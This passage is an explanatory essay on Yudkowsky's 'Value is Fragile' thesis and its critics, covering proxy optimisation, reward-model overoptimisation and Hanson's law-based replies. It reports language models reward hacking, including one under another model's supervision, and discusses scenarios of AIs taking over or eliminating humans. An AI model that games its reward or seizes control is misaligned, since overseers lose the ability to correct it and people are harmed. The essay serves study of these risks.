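# Yudkowsky's "Value is Fragile" and the case for accepting value drift in our successors

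## What the 2009 essay claims

The fragility of value is the thesis that if a powerful agent optimised the future for human values with even a small part missing or distorted, nearly all the future's worth would be lost. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed it in his essay *Value is Fragile* on 29 January 2009. Opponents such as the economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel reply that descendants have never kept their ancestors' values, and that humanity should accept or even welcome similar changes in its artificial successors. A successor is any later agent, human, posthuman or artificial, that takes over shaping the future.

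The dispute mixes the question of whether humans would be safe among successors with other values with the question of whether the future those successors made would be worth having. Yudkowsky's essay is about the second question. The two can have different answers. Successors might treat the last humans kindly and then fill the galaxy with nothing anyone could care about, or they might eliminate humans and build something splendid.

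The essay appeared on Overcoming Bias, a blog whose main authors from its launch in November 2006 were Hanson and Yudkowsky, according to the EA Forum's short history of LessWrong, which grew out of the blog. Yudkowsky recalls on his website's *Overcoming Bias* page that he posted to the blog every day from August 2007 to May 2009. *Value is Fragile* came at the end of his posts on "Fun Theory", which deal with what would make a future worth living in and whether its inhabitants would ever run out of things to enjoy. He estimated that its thesis depends on about three quarters of everything he had posted on the blog. Rather than repeat those arguments, he states the conclusion, gives three illustrations and replies to one kind of opponent, so some of the supporting steps are found only in other posts.

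### The thesis and its terms

Yudkowsky's thesis is that "any Future not shaped by a goal system with detailed reliable inheritance from ...".

The capitalised "Future" covers everything that minds from Earth will ever make of the part of the universe they can reach. A goal system is whatever an agent uses to rank outcomes when it chooses what to do, and the claim concerns the one that ends up in control. The inheritance must be "detailed", so a slogan such as "maximise happiness" is not enough, and "reliable", so that no pieces are lost in the transfer. Inheritance is looser than copying, since children inherit a good deal from their parents without being replicas of them. Yudkowsky does not define "metamorals", but he uses the word for the standards by which people judge and revise their moral views. Someone who gives up a prejudice after seeing that it is unfair has applied one. "Worth"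 means worth by these human standards, even though a machine whose only goal was paperclips would rank a universe of paperclips highly. Yudkowsky expects the worthless outcome "with very high probability", not with certainty.

Much of the reasoning turns on a distinction that Yudkowsky had drawn in an earlier post, *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*. A terminal value is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental value is something it wants because it helps to get something else. His example is a woman with pneumonia. Her brother wants to give her penicillin, but only because he expects it to cure her, and if he came to believe that penicillin would kill her he would fight to keep it away. His wish that she should live does not hang on any further result in that way. Yudkowsky sketches an ideal decision-maker that scores each action *a* by adding up the utility *U* of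 every outcome *o* that might follow, weighted by its probability:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) · *U*(*o*)

The utility function *U* contains the agent's terminal values. Instrumental values have no separate term in the formula and come entirely from the probabilities, which represent the agent's beliefs about what leads to what. Learning more about the world will therefore change an agent's instrumental values, but it won't add a missing term to *U*.

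### Complexity and fragility

People often confuse fragility with a different thesis, the complexity of value. An entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI alignment research, defines complexity as the claim that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity. Something's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it in full, so the claim is that a few simple rules cannot generate everything people care about. Fragility concerns what happens when a small part of those values is lost or wrong. In the entry's analogy, dialling nine of a phone number's ten digits correctly does not connect a caller to someone 90% similar to the friend they wanted to reach.

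Neither thesis implies the other. A telephone number contains very little information, but one wrong digit makes it useless. A photograph contains far more and is still recognizable after losing many pixels. Human values could be complex in the same way as a photograph, so that a slightly wrong version of them would lead to a slightly worse future.

In *Complexity of value*, a reference page he last edited in 2016, Yudkowsky distinguishes the complexity of value from its fragility. To illustrate complexity, he asks the reader to imagine explaining "worthwhile happiness" to an AI. The AI first proposes a universe full of tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After some correction it proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and after more correction a human living in a simulation. The teacher then has to start explaining why relationships should be with real people.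 Each correction adds a fact that the earlier ones did not contain. To illustrate fragility, he supposes that an exact definition of worthwhile happiness takes up 1,000 bytes. An AI with 950 of those bytes might produce 0% of the possible value, rather than the 95% one would naively expect, for instance because the missing 50 bytes required somebody to be conscious.

Yudkowsky also argues that nobody will find a short formula for all of human values. Most strings of 1,000 bytes have no shorter description, and at most about one in 2^80 can be compressed to 990 bytes. But this applies to strings picked at random, and human values come from natural selection and history, which may have left more pattern in them. Yudkowsky concedes that there is no general proof, only a strong expectation and a record of failed attempts, such as Jeremy Bentham's reduction of all value to pleasure.

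### Three minds with one value missing

The case for fragility in the 2009 essay rests on three imagined minds. Each has nearly all of human value and lacks one piece.

One of the minds Yudkowsky imagines lacks boredom, by which he means the desire not to do the same thing over and over. It spends the rest of time, across all the space it can reach, replaying a single highly optimised experience. To reconstruct why, suppose that every experience uses the same resources and that the mind values a future at the sum of the values of the experiences in it. If it has the resources for a trillion experiences, it does best by finding the most valuable one and running it a trillion times. An agent with a human sort of boredom would choose differently, because it values the second run of an experience less than the first run of something new.

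In *In Praise of Boredom*, a post from earlier the same month, Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent agent can explore without getting bored. His example is the paperclip maximiser, the stock example of a capable agent whose only terminal value is something worthless to humans. At first, such an agent would put much thought into better ways of making paperclips. As the search yielded less, it would think less and manufacture more, using the best method found so far. It explores only as a means to making more paperclips, and stops when exploring no longer helps. Humans evolved to be restless because exploring was useful, but they now want novelty for its own sake.

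The same post also considers a value that is distorted rather than missing. Human boredom is selective. People do not tire of breathing, but they do tire of replaying one video-game level, even if the pixels change shade each time. Yudkowsky imagines aliens who count fewer things as the same, so the new shade is enough to keep them interested. They can get bored, but by human standards most of their civilisation is still one thing repeated. A distorted value may therefore do as much harm as a missing one. Commenters objected that many people are happy with repeated pleasures, which raises the question of how far the example reflects Yudkowsky's own taste.

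Another of the three minds knows which feelings humans most enjoy but not that those feelings are supposed to be about something. It feels that it has made a great discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend, without doing any of these things. Yudkowsky says it has become its own "experience machine", the philosopher Robert Nozick's name for a device that would give its user any experience on demand. In his view, the future would be good if the mind also pursued the things those feelings are about.

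The remaining mind has the reverse defect of placing no value on conscious experience. It becomes an optimiser that makes genuine discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky admitted that he did not quite know this to be possible, because consciousness still confused him to some extent. If anything clever enough to make discoveries has to be conscious, such a future is impossible. This doubt does not apply to the other two examples, which both allow for conscious minds.

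Yudkowsky added a qualification that summaries of the essay often drop: "Not every single blow will shatter all value". He claims that several different losses would each be fatal, which allows for many others that would not be. Losing the taste for spicy food, for example, would not make a civilisation worthless. The danger of an imperfect transfer therefore depends on which values are lost and how likely those are to be vital.

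*In Praise of Boredom* comes nearest to naming the vital values. Yudkowsky calls any such list a "fool's errand" but offers one: sympathy, boredom and consciousness. He writes that losing any of them would mean losing most of the expected value of the future. But he also says that if an alien species had independently evolved just these few things, humans might want to be its friends. This is hard to reconcile with the thesis, because those aliens would have inherited nothing from humanity, yet their future would apparently still be worth something. The two passages are consistent only if inheritance matters because it is the one dependable way to get the right values, and another species could still arrive at them by luck.

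### The argument in steps

Behind the examples lies a more general argument, which Yudkowsky scatters through the essay. In order it runs as follows.

1. Good outcomes occur only where some agent's values aim at them.
2. The values that recognise a good future are physically present only in human brains.
3. Most possible minds lack those values.
4. An agent that lacks them has no reason to restore them.
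5. So if they drop out of whatever controls the future, the loss is permanent.

Humanity is one large exception to the opening premise. Evolution had no goal, yet it produced creatures who love and make discoveries. Yudkowsky acknowledges this when he writes of the "morally miraculous stupidity of evolution". The premise is more plausible as a claim about a future already controlled by a strong optimiser, which leaves little to accident.

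"Value is Fragile" claims that in 2009 the right values existed only in human brains, leaving aside any aliens. The claim is about values that move an agent to act, since a machine might hold an accurate description of everything humans want and give that description no weight in its choices.

The claim about most possible minds is the most open to challenge of the five. People build successors, train them or give birth to them rather than drawing them at random from all possible minds, and any of these processes might favour minds more like ours. Yudkowsky supports the premise by arguing that human values come from a peculiar history, in which strategies that once helped with reproduction became things people want for their own sake. It follows that a mind with a different history need not have those values. This leaves open how likely the minds people actually make are to lack them.

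Yudkowsky's claim that an agent without these values would not bring them back is better supported. The agent would have to judge any change to its goals by its present standard, because it has no other. This is his reply to an imagined critic who thinks that a superintelligence would surely notice that its goals were foolish and rewrite them. A paperclip maximiser that considered learning to love music would decline because doing so would result in fewer paperclips.

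These points support the claim that the loss would be permanent. They do not alone show that a small error would cause it, because a successor with most of human value might still produce most of the future's worth. Yudkowsky relies on the three imagined minds to argue that a small error is enough.

### The cosmopolitan objection

In the essay, Yudkowsky answers a cosmopolitan who would gladly leave the future to strange minds with strange goals and who finds it bigoted to insist on human goals. Yudkowsky replies that he wants the strange minds too. He thinks that if things go well, the future will hold a galaxy of beings who look nothing like humans and whose pleasures he could never share.

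Yudkowsky disagrees with the cosmopolitan about what would produce a future that has many kinds of mind and is greater than the past. The wish for such a future is itself a human value, which only some humans hold and a paperclip maximiser does not. He argues that people who picture a future without human values tend to picture interesting aliens because their own values shape what they imagine without their noticing. His test is to ask them about a universe tiled with paperclips by an optimiser that feels nothing. If they object, they do have standards for the future, and something has to carry those standards forward.

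Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, restated the point in 2023 in *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*. Humans have selfish desires, such as wanting vanilla ice cream, and inclusive ones, such as wanting everybody to have ice cream they enjoy. The inclusive desire is broader, but it is no more likely to arise on its own in an artificial mind. Humans may hope that an ant queen gets what she wants, but she has no such wish for them. In the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares add that a mind without cosmopolitan values would probably use up the resources that other civilisations need, so a cosmopolitan who hands it power would defeat their own aims.

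The reply is effective against anyone who claims to have no standards for the future, but less effective against someone who has standards and expects our successors to meet them. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano summarized this second position in a comment on Soares's post, because he thought Soares had misunderstood it. On this view, the paperclip example is persuasive only because it assumes, quite unrealistically, that what AI systems bring about will be sterile.

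Yudkowsky's argument allows successors to revise the opinions of 2009. He writes that an inventor may drop an old design rule to build a better mousetrap, but that this is different from dropping all rules and heaping up wood shavings. The inventor still judges designs by a higher rule. Moral improvement likewise needs a criterion, so he wants successors to inherit metamorals along with morals. In a 2011 paper, *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*, he proposed treating human values as "a basis for further normalization and reflection". The 2025 supplement calls a civilisation locked for ever into 21st-century values "outright dystopian".

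Yudkowsky welcomes reflective change and fears value drift. Reflective change comes from learning and argument, and the agent that undergoes it endorses it by its own standards. Value drift is a change over time in what a population or line of agents wants, which its earlier members did not choose or endorse. The two are easy to tell apart within one lifetime but much harder to tell apart over many. Suppose each generation revises its values carefully, by the best standards it has, but the result after a hundred generations would appal the founders. The latest generation would call the whole course reflective change, while the founders would call it drift. The 2009 essay contains no rule for deciding between them.

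## Does a small error in values destroy nearly all value?

The fragility thesis combines three claims. The first, sensitivity, is that a small difference between two sets of values is enough to make the best future by one set nearly worthless by the other. The second, rarity, is that a successor will not develop missing values on its own. The third, pressure, is that some agent will optimise the future hard for the wrong values. If any of these claims is false, a successor with slightly wrong values may still make a good future.

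### Sensitivity

Each of the three minds in Yudkowsky's essay lacks an entire value, such as boredom. Katja Grace (2019), in *But exactly how complex and fragile?*, objected that this is a special kind of small difference. She compared leaving consciousness out of a description of a good future to leaving the nostrils out of a description of a face. Grace, who co-founded the research group AI Impacts, expected milder mistakes from a machine-learning system that studied many examples of human flourishing. A system that learns from photographs has an imperfect idea of a face, but the faces it produces still look like faces. She thought that even a written description might come close if a hundred people worked on it for a hundred years. She granted that neither method would capture human values exactly, but doubted that the remaining error would destroy all value.

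In 2019 this was partly a forecast about what machines could learn, and that part has come true. Image generators produce faces that people mistake for photographs, and language models can discuss human values in detail. It is harder to say what happens when a system searches for whatever scores highest by its learned standard. An image generator normally produces images like those it learned from, while an optimiser in charge of the future would look for the most extreme case it could find. When researchers adjust an image to excite a neural network as strongly as possible, with no other constraint, they often get noise and strange patterns. One defender of Grace's comparison replied that modern face generators do not fail in this way, however hard one pushes them.

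Experiments on language models have found a similar gap between learning a standard and maximising it. Developers often train these models to score highly on a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people will prefer. Leo Gao and colleagues found in 2023 that after enough of this training, the predicted score keeps rising while the true score falls. The philosopher Sven Neth calls this pattern proxy failure in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026).

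Models also act on faulty objectives by exploiting errors in their reward, which researchers call reward hacking. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Bowen Baker and colleagues as a case where a model did this even under another model's supervision. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes most recorded examples of reward hacking as benign. This fits Grace's view that somewhat wrong values need not be ruinous, but it also fits the fragility thesis, because that thesis concerns agents strong enough to reshape the whole future.

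The general argument for sensitivity draws on Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reconstructs the argument in *An even deeper atheism* (2024). Two sets of values can agree closely about the options an agent usually considers. A powerful optimiser searches a far larger range of options, where the agreement may break down. If it breaks down completely, the option that ranks highest by one set of values is no better than a random option by the other, and a random arrangement of matter contains nothing most people would value. Carlsmith says this is the closest thing to a formal argument for fragility that he knows of, but he notes that it still needs an explanation of when and why the agreement breaks down.

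This reasoning applies to any two agents, human or machine, whose values differ slightly even after each has reflected on them. If sensitivity holds in general, a future optimised intensely for the values of one will be worth little to the other.

If value is fragile, one person's ideal future could therefore be worthless by another person's standards. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with a universe that repeats one blissful experience, or with life in an experience machine, and by Yudkowsky's standard their ideal futures are worthless. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians, who want to minimise suffering, agree on many everyday questions. But given unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians would prefer to leave it empty.

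Defenders of the thesis can answer that humans would agree if they reflected for long enough. Carlsmith calls this a convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Robin Hanson similarly objects that the argument proves too much, because it would also count against humanity's own descendants. Carlsmith expects that a great many humans, given such power, would bring about something far better than paperclips. If he is right, some differences in values would not destroy nearly all value, and the same may be true of some differences between humans and AI systems.

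### Rarity

It would matter less if an agent lacked some of our values, provided useful habits of mind reliably turned into values. Curiosity helps an agent find better ways to get what it wants, and a dislike of repetition stops it from settling for a poor method. An imagined critic in *Value is Fragile* concludes that boredom must be universal, because minds without it would die out.

Yudkowsky replies that a mind can do well without boredom. His paperclip maximiser, for example, looks for better methods only while the search is worthwhile. He expects the vast majority of possible expected-utility maximisers to do the same, exploring only as much as is efficient and then repeating the best thing they have found. He writes in *In Praise of Boredom* that evolved aliens might or might not have acquired the human taste for novelty.

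Readers disputed this. One pointed out that fruit flies and coast guards search in the same irregular pattern because it is mathematically efficient, so exploration may be less peculiar to humans than Yudkowsky believed. Another objected to treating all possible minds as equally likely, since evolution produces some kinds far more often than others and may more easily produce a creature that explores forever than one that knows when to stop.

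The objections make it plausible that many minds would explore, but they do not establish that many would value novelty for itself. The difference becomes important once exploration stops being useful for an agent's other goals. If the universe is rich enough that exploration is always useful, an agent with purely instrumental curiosity might keep making discoveries for as long as any human would wish.

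In a comment below the 2009 essay, Yudkowsky roughly estimated how likely other minds were to share three human traits. For an evolved alien species, he rated the probability of something like pleasure and pain as high, of a human sort of boredom as medium and of a sense of humour as low. He rated pleasure and pain as high because he thought natural selection could produce learning from rewards more easily than reasoning about consequences. For a paperclip maximiser that had grown out of self-improving code or was programmed by careless humans, he rated pleasure and pain as medium, and boredom and humour as low.

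He offered little argument for these ratings, but they imply that how rare a value is depends on how a mind comes about. Today's language models fit neither of his categories. Their developers train them on a vast amount of human writing and then on human judgements of their answers. This training gives them a way to acquire human values that the paperclip maximiser lacked, but it does not guarantee that they will acquire them or act on them.

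### Pressure

An agent with wrong values does little damage if it cannot impose them. The danger is clearest if there is a singleton, a single agent or coalition with lasting control over the whole future. Grace thought the usual argument for fragility relied on a similar scenario, in which an AI takes over suddenly and keeps its values forever. If AI systems instead gain influence gradually, and people can still modify and replace them, the outcome depends on whether people can correct them as fast as their influence grows. She noted that the world is already full of powerful processes that do not aim at broad human values, such as corporations and political competition, and that law and social pressure partly restrain them.

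Competition could weaken the pressure in other ways. An agent with rivals must spend resources on defence and trade, and it cannot turn every star into its favourite object if others own most of them. Rivals may also force it to keep exploring, because an agent that stops improving falls behind.

But many agents with wrong values are no substitute for one with the right values. They might divide the universe, and one might fill its share with paperclips and another with staples. To a human this would be no better than paperclips everywhere. They might also agree on a compromise goal and pursue it together, which would create a singleton after all. A world of competing agents avoids losing nearly all value only if some of them hold human values, or if the competition itself keeps producing things humans would value.

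Pressure also depends on how an agent chooses. Cross and colleagues recommend research on designs such as the quantiliser, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016 and which picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of available actions. Suppose one disastrous action among a thousand gets the top score by mistake. A maximiser always picks it, while a quantiliser that chooses evenly from the top tenth has a one in a hundred chance of picking it.

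### Leaving a value out

Mathematical models can show when a small error is ruinous. They usually involve a proxy, a set of values similar but not identical to the intended ones. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world by a list of attributes that a human cares about. The human's utility rises with each attribute, but resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one means less of another. A robot receives a proxy that includes only some of the attributes and keeps changing the world to raise its score on that proxy.

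They prove that if this process settles, every attribute the proxy omits ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the robot could lower it slightly to increase an attribute the proxy includes.

Whether this ruins the outcome depends on how the attributes combine. In the paper's example, the designers of a recommendation system care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The following calculation is not in the paper. The best outcome sets each attribute to 5, for a total of 20. If the system maximises only revenue plus engagement quality, and no attribute can fall below zero, those two each rise to about 7.1, diversity and well-being drop to zero, and the total is about 14.1. The designers lose only 29% of the achievable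 utility, even though the system ignores two of the four attributes they value.

If utility were the product of the four attributes, the best outcome would be worth 625 and the proxy's choice would be worth nothing. Yudkowsky treats consciousness and boredom like factors in a product, where no amount of other goods makes up for a zero. Someone who thinks human values mostly combine by addition has much less reason to accept that value is fragile.

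Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show, more alarmingly, that if an omitted attribute can fall far enough, optimizing a proxy that omits it can eventually drive utility down to any level, however low. This happens for every such proxy exactly when, for every number *u*, the set of states that satisfy the resource limit and have utility of at least *u* is compact. Roughly, compactness here means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than *u*.

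Neth argues that this condition is both too weak and too strong to explain proxy failure. It is too weak because attributes may have a floor that limits the damage. In his example, true utility is happiness *x* plus beauty *y*, neither of which can fall below zero, and limited resources keep 2^*x* + 2^*y* at or below 20. An agent that starts with 2 of each and maximises only happiness ends with about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. Total utility rises from 4 to about 4.25, although about 6.6 was possible. If the agent had started with 3 of each, utility would have fallen from 6 to about 4.25.

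The condition is too strong because it excludes every utility function with a lower limit, and proxies can clearly fail even when things can only get so bad. Neth adds that the model covers only proxies that leave something out. A proxy could also include everything but get the weights wrong.

The same model contains two remedies. If the robot holds fixed every attribute the proxy leaves out, and the proxy scores the rest as the human would, any gain in the proxy's score is a real gain for the human. The human can also keep updating the proxy to name the attributes that currently matter most. This produces steady improvement for a while, as long as the robot wastes nothing and does not change the world faster than the human can react. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that combining the two methods leads to the best possible state. Their results support Grace's emphasis on correction, but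 only if the robot lets people keep changing its goals.

### Proxies that pass a test

Cross and colleagues ask whether testing an agent's values before deployment could catch every dangerous proxy. They call a proxy catastrophic if expected human value falls to its lowest possible level as optimisation pressure grows without limit, for every method of optimisation and every starting distribution that gives every state some probability.

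In one of their models, the world is continuous and bounded, like a fixed number of atoms in a box, and human value runs from 0 to 1. A proxy passes the test if the probability that it differs from human value by more than a tolerance α is less than β. They prove that for any α and β above zero, some catastrophic proxy passes. To construct one, they start with the true values and add a thin spike at the worst state, raising that state's score from 0 to 1. The spike can be so thin that random checks almost never land on it, but a strong enough optimiser will steer towards it.

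A proxy that rises with every attribute humans care about can still cause harm if it trades those attributes off differently than humans do. Cross and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs a restaurant and values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. It may still serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely. More generally, for any outcome in which no attribute can rise without another falling, some proxy of this kind ranks that outcome highest, so the possible damage depends on how bad the worst of these outcomes is. Human value can fall to its minimum only if the set of possible outcomes has an unusual shape.

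Their simplest model has a finite number of states. In their example, an agent controls two switches at a railway junction, and the trains crash if both turn. The proxy agrees with human values about everything except the crash.

| Setting | Human value | Proxy value |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

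The figures below show how the harm grows as optimisation gets stronger. The four settings start with equal odds, and each is then weighted by exp(*k* × proxy value), where *k* is the strength of optimisation. The figures are this report's own calculation from the paper's table. The last column shows, for comparison, the result when the agent optimises for the human values themselves.

| *k* | Expected human value, optimising the proxy | Expected human value, optimising human values |
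|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.87 |
| 50 | 0.006 | 0.90 |

Under the proxy, the probability of a crash rises from 25% with no optimisation to about 70% at *k* = 10 and 99% at *k* = 50. Expected value starts to fall at once because the error affects a large share of the settings, one in four. In a world with thousands of settings and one such error, mild optimisation could raise expected value before stronger optimisation lowered it.

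Cross and colleagues prove that catastrophic proxies exist, but they don't prove that training is likely to produce them. They regard the spiked proxy as unnatural and expect that most natural proxies that pass a strict test will be well aligned with humanity. Calculating the odds that training produces a catastrophic proxy would require a probability distribution over the values that training can produce. Machine learning seems to favour simple functions, but how likely this makes any particular function depends on the language used to measure simplicity.

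Marklund and colleagues make the stronger claim that catastrophe is the usual result when a sufficiently capable agent pursues a fixed goal that depends only on outcomes. A humanoid robot with random, untrained controls falls over and does no harm, but a superintelligent robot with a random goal might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. Under their conditions, a designer could make such an agent safe only by conveying an impractically large amount of information about human preferences. Here the complexity of value does support the claim that value is fragile, because complex values take more information to convey.

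Marklund and colleagues' result applies to settings where optimising a random goal produces almost nothing of value, which is already close to what Yudkowsky believes about most possible minds. It does not cover agents that learn to imitate human actions, or agents whose goals people keep revising. The researchers also find that, even with a fixed goal, limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount averts catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes.

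## Robin Hanson: values will change anyway, and law matters more

In a comment on *Value is Fragile*, Robin Hanson wrote that he had read all of Yudkowsky's posts and still disagreed with their conclusion. He asked whether the universe had been "terribly lucky" to produce human-like values, or whether good values would become improbable only in the stage after ours. Yudkowsky answered that people who call evolution's path to human values fortunate are judging it by those same values. A species that had evolved different values would think its own history just as fortunate.

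If every creature approves of the history that produced it, our ancestors might have thought, by their own values, that history went wrong in producing us, and our successors will probably approve of whatever produces them. Hanson has used this symmetry ever since to argue that our successors, artificial or not, will have different values from ours. He argues separately that humans can live safely among successors who want different things.

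### Law before shared values

In 2009 Hanson asked his law and economics students what sort of robots they would like in the future. Most wanted weak, short-lived robots that were easy to kill and had no values of their own. At a workshop around the same time, most of the two dozen experts were willing to accept powerful robots but thought it very important that they have the right values. Hanson thought both groups were worrying about the wrong thing. People who have to emigrate look for a country where their skills are in demand, the things they like are cheap and the law protects them from theft and violence, rather than choosing one by its answers to the World Values Survey.

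Hanson compared living among vastly more capable robots to choosing a country to retire to. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they live on what they own and mainly need their neighbours to respect property rights. In a very rich economy, he expected humanity's "retirement income" to buy a comfortable place, though not a central one, provided that the robots kept the peace among themselves with the same law that protected humans. A robot that helped to rob the humans would then weaken its own protection against other robots.

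Hanson extended the argument in *Seek Peace, Not Values* (2010), a reply to the philosopher David Chalmers. Chalmers had warned that humans could not expect to survive in the long run under a powerful AI that valued scientific progress but was neutral about human existence. Hanson replied that people have the same fears about foreigners. An instinctive fear of strangers made sense for our ancestors, who could keep the peace only with people they knew. Trade, contracts and treaties now keep the peace between people with little in common. Rich newcomers might outbid humans for scarce things such as houses with sea views, but this would be less of a problem if robots had different tastes and preferred mountains. Newcomers might also start wars or steal, which societies prevent mainly through commitments and monitoring.

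He also recalled that when cars replaced horses, people who loved working with horses could expect lower wages. The horses did far worse, because most could no longer do enough useful work to cover their upkeep. Hanson thought modest savings and secure property rights would spare humans' descendants that fate. Horses owned nothing, so by this comparison, human survival depends on whether property rights last.

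Many readers doubted that shared laws would last, because robots with nearly all the power could exterminate humans and take their property. In *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers* (2009), Hanson replied that most societies already contain groups that could do this to others. Short people could kill all the tall people tonight, and workers could kill retirees. They don't, partly because such a plot is hard to organise and partly because each plotter would fear being among the next victims. Victims who are well integrated into society would also hear of the plan early, retaliate and suggest other targets. Hanson therefore wanted robots to live and trade among humans under shared institutions, and to gain power gradually and peacefully. He acknowledged that violence is more common between groups that live apart. One reader objected that genocide has not been rare in the past two centuries.

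Katja Grace had thought law would protect humans only while AI was about as weak as they were, but Hanson's argument partly changed her mind. She described law as a promise by a very large group to side with whoever is being dominated. Two of the forces that uphold this promise do not depend on human nature. Anyone who tries to recruit a majority for a robbery risks exposure and punishment, and a successful robbery makes the next one easier, so many of the robbers have reason to fear becoming victims themselves. Other forces, such as compassion, may be peculiar to humans. Grace concluded that humans' weakness need not matter as long as there are many powerful agents and none of them can easily organise a majority against the law.

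Grace also saw how this protection could fail. If society has one obvious dividing line, everyone can guess where the others will stop applying the law, so plotters hardly need to communicate. The robbers can also tell themselves that their victims were a special case and nobody else is next. The line between humans and machines may be the most obvious one any society has had, but Grace hoped that a wide variety of robots and robot-human mixtures would blur it.

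In *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* (2024), Carlsmith objects more broadly that Hanson too readily assumes that legal and social incentives will still protect humans once AIs have most of the hard power. A commenter defended Hanson by comparing AIs to clever people, who could defeat everyone else if they united but do not think of themselves as a side. Another replied that humans might fare much the same even if the AIs never united, unless many of the AIs were reliably on humanity's side.

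Grace gave another reason to prefer law. Outsiders can check whether an agent obeys a simple rule much more easily than they can check what it values. An inspector can find out whether a company gives its workers toilet breaks, but can hardly tell whether its break policy is the best one by some shared set of values. But she thought values would matter most if the first advanced AI became so powerful that nobody except its programmer had a say. The case for law is therefore strongest in a world with many agents, which is also where Yudkowsky's argument has the least force.

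Even if the law held perfectly, it would only keep humans safe. Robots could respect every human property right and still turn the unowned part of the galaxy into paperclips. Hanson imagined the retired humans watching the robots' world "in wonder", which assumes that the robots' world would contain something wonderful.

### An argument against every descendant

Hanson developed his argument about the worth of the future in a 2012 comment on *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, a chapter in which Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon warned about advanced AI. He observed that humanity's power has grown at an increasing rate, and that values have changed faster when power grew faster. So unless lifespans shrink, people live alongside younger generations whose values and powers differ more and more from their own. Hanson quoted Muehlhauser and Salamon's fear that AI would be superior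 to humans and might destroy what humans value, but he replaced the words for machines with "descendants". He thought the concern still made sense, because it depended on differences in power and values and hardly at all on what the descendants were made of.

Muehlhauser and Salamon wanted the world to slow down until it could build AI with stable and desirable goals. Hanson called people with such aims "value totalitarians", by analogy with rulers who sacrifice economic growth to keep political control. The slowdown plan would work only if every team building AI agreed to use good values, or if the first team to succeed used good values and then stopped all the others. Hanson doubted this was feasible and distrusted the concentration of power it would require, though he granted that the plan deserved consideration.

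Yudkowsky had already answered a similar charge in *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), written during a debate with Hanson. He said the builders of a friendly AI would try to find what the whole human species would agree on after reflection, rather than give the AI their personal values. He thought it unfair to call this "declaring total war on the rest of humanity". His answer addresses whose values the AI would have, but not Hanson's worry about who would have the power to install them.

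In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), Hanson went further and argued that AIs are literally our descendants. He uses "genes" to mean anything that codes for the behaviour of a creature and its descendants, and he thinks most human genes in this sense have been in culture for at least ten thousand years. Developers now give AI systems tendencies to express and value things like laughter, friendship, art and law, and those systems will tend to pass them on to the AIs they help to build. Hanson concludes that fearing AIs for their strangeness is an evolutionary mistake, because natural selection favours creatures that indulge their descendants, even very different ones.

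Hanson defended this use of the word "descendant" in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*. In the general theory of Darwinian selection, a descendant is any later thing that resembles an earlier thing that helped cause it, so even a novel or a computer virus counts. The descendants most worth indulging inherit many of our features, need our support, can spread widely and do least harm to our other descendants. By that last criterion, an AI that exterminated humanity's children would be a poor candidate. A commenter objected that stretching the word doesn't give people a reason to care about AIs as they care about their children. Evolution may explain why parents love their children, but that doesn't mean they should love whatever evolution would favour.

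In the Quillette essay, Hanson also wrote that AIs were "at least decades" from being able to replace humans on most job tasks, a forecast that now looks doubtful. According to the evaluator METR, AI models in March 2025 succeeded about half the time on software tasks that took a skilled person about an hour. By late 2026 they often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Software is only one kind of work, so this does not show that AI can do most jobs, but it leaves much less reason to count on decades. Hanson's confidence that there will be plenty of time to notice and correct problems depends on this forecast, though his claim that AIs are our descendants does not.

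Hanson (2025) put the argument most sharply on 17 September in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He attributes two main arguments to Yudkowsky and Soares. The first is that the process that forms a mind is a poor guide to what it will want in new circumstances. Few could have predicted from natural selection that humans would like ice cream or use contraception, and likewise nobody can predict what an AI will want once it is far more powerful. Most of the things it could want are easier to get without humans, so it will kill them. The second is that happiness and anything else of value are rare among possible minds, so AIs will probably have little of either.

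Hanson objects that these arguments apply equally to our biological and cultural descendants. Selection and training will change them too, so the same reasoning implies that they will be joyless and will kill anyone weaker than themselves. Few people believe this about their great-grandchildren, so he concludes that something must be wrong with the reasoning. He doubts three claims in particular.

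- **Joy is very rare.** Hanson says only that it seems likely to be common. Yudkowsky and Soares think a machine could feel joy if people carefully gave it the ability. Neither view rests on much evidence about minds unlike those of animals.
- **Training reveals nothing about later wants.** One reader protested that the book makes only the milder claim that the details are unpredictable. Hanson answered that if developers could predict the broad features of an AI's values, they could choose broad features they liked. That would be enough only if values are not fragile.
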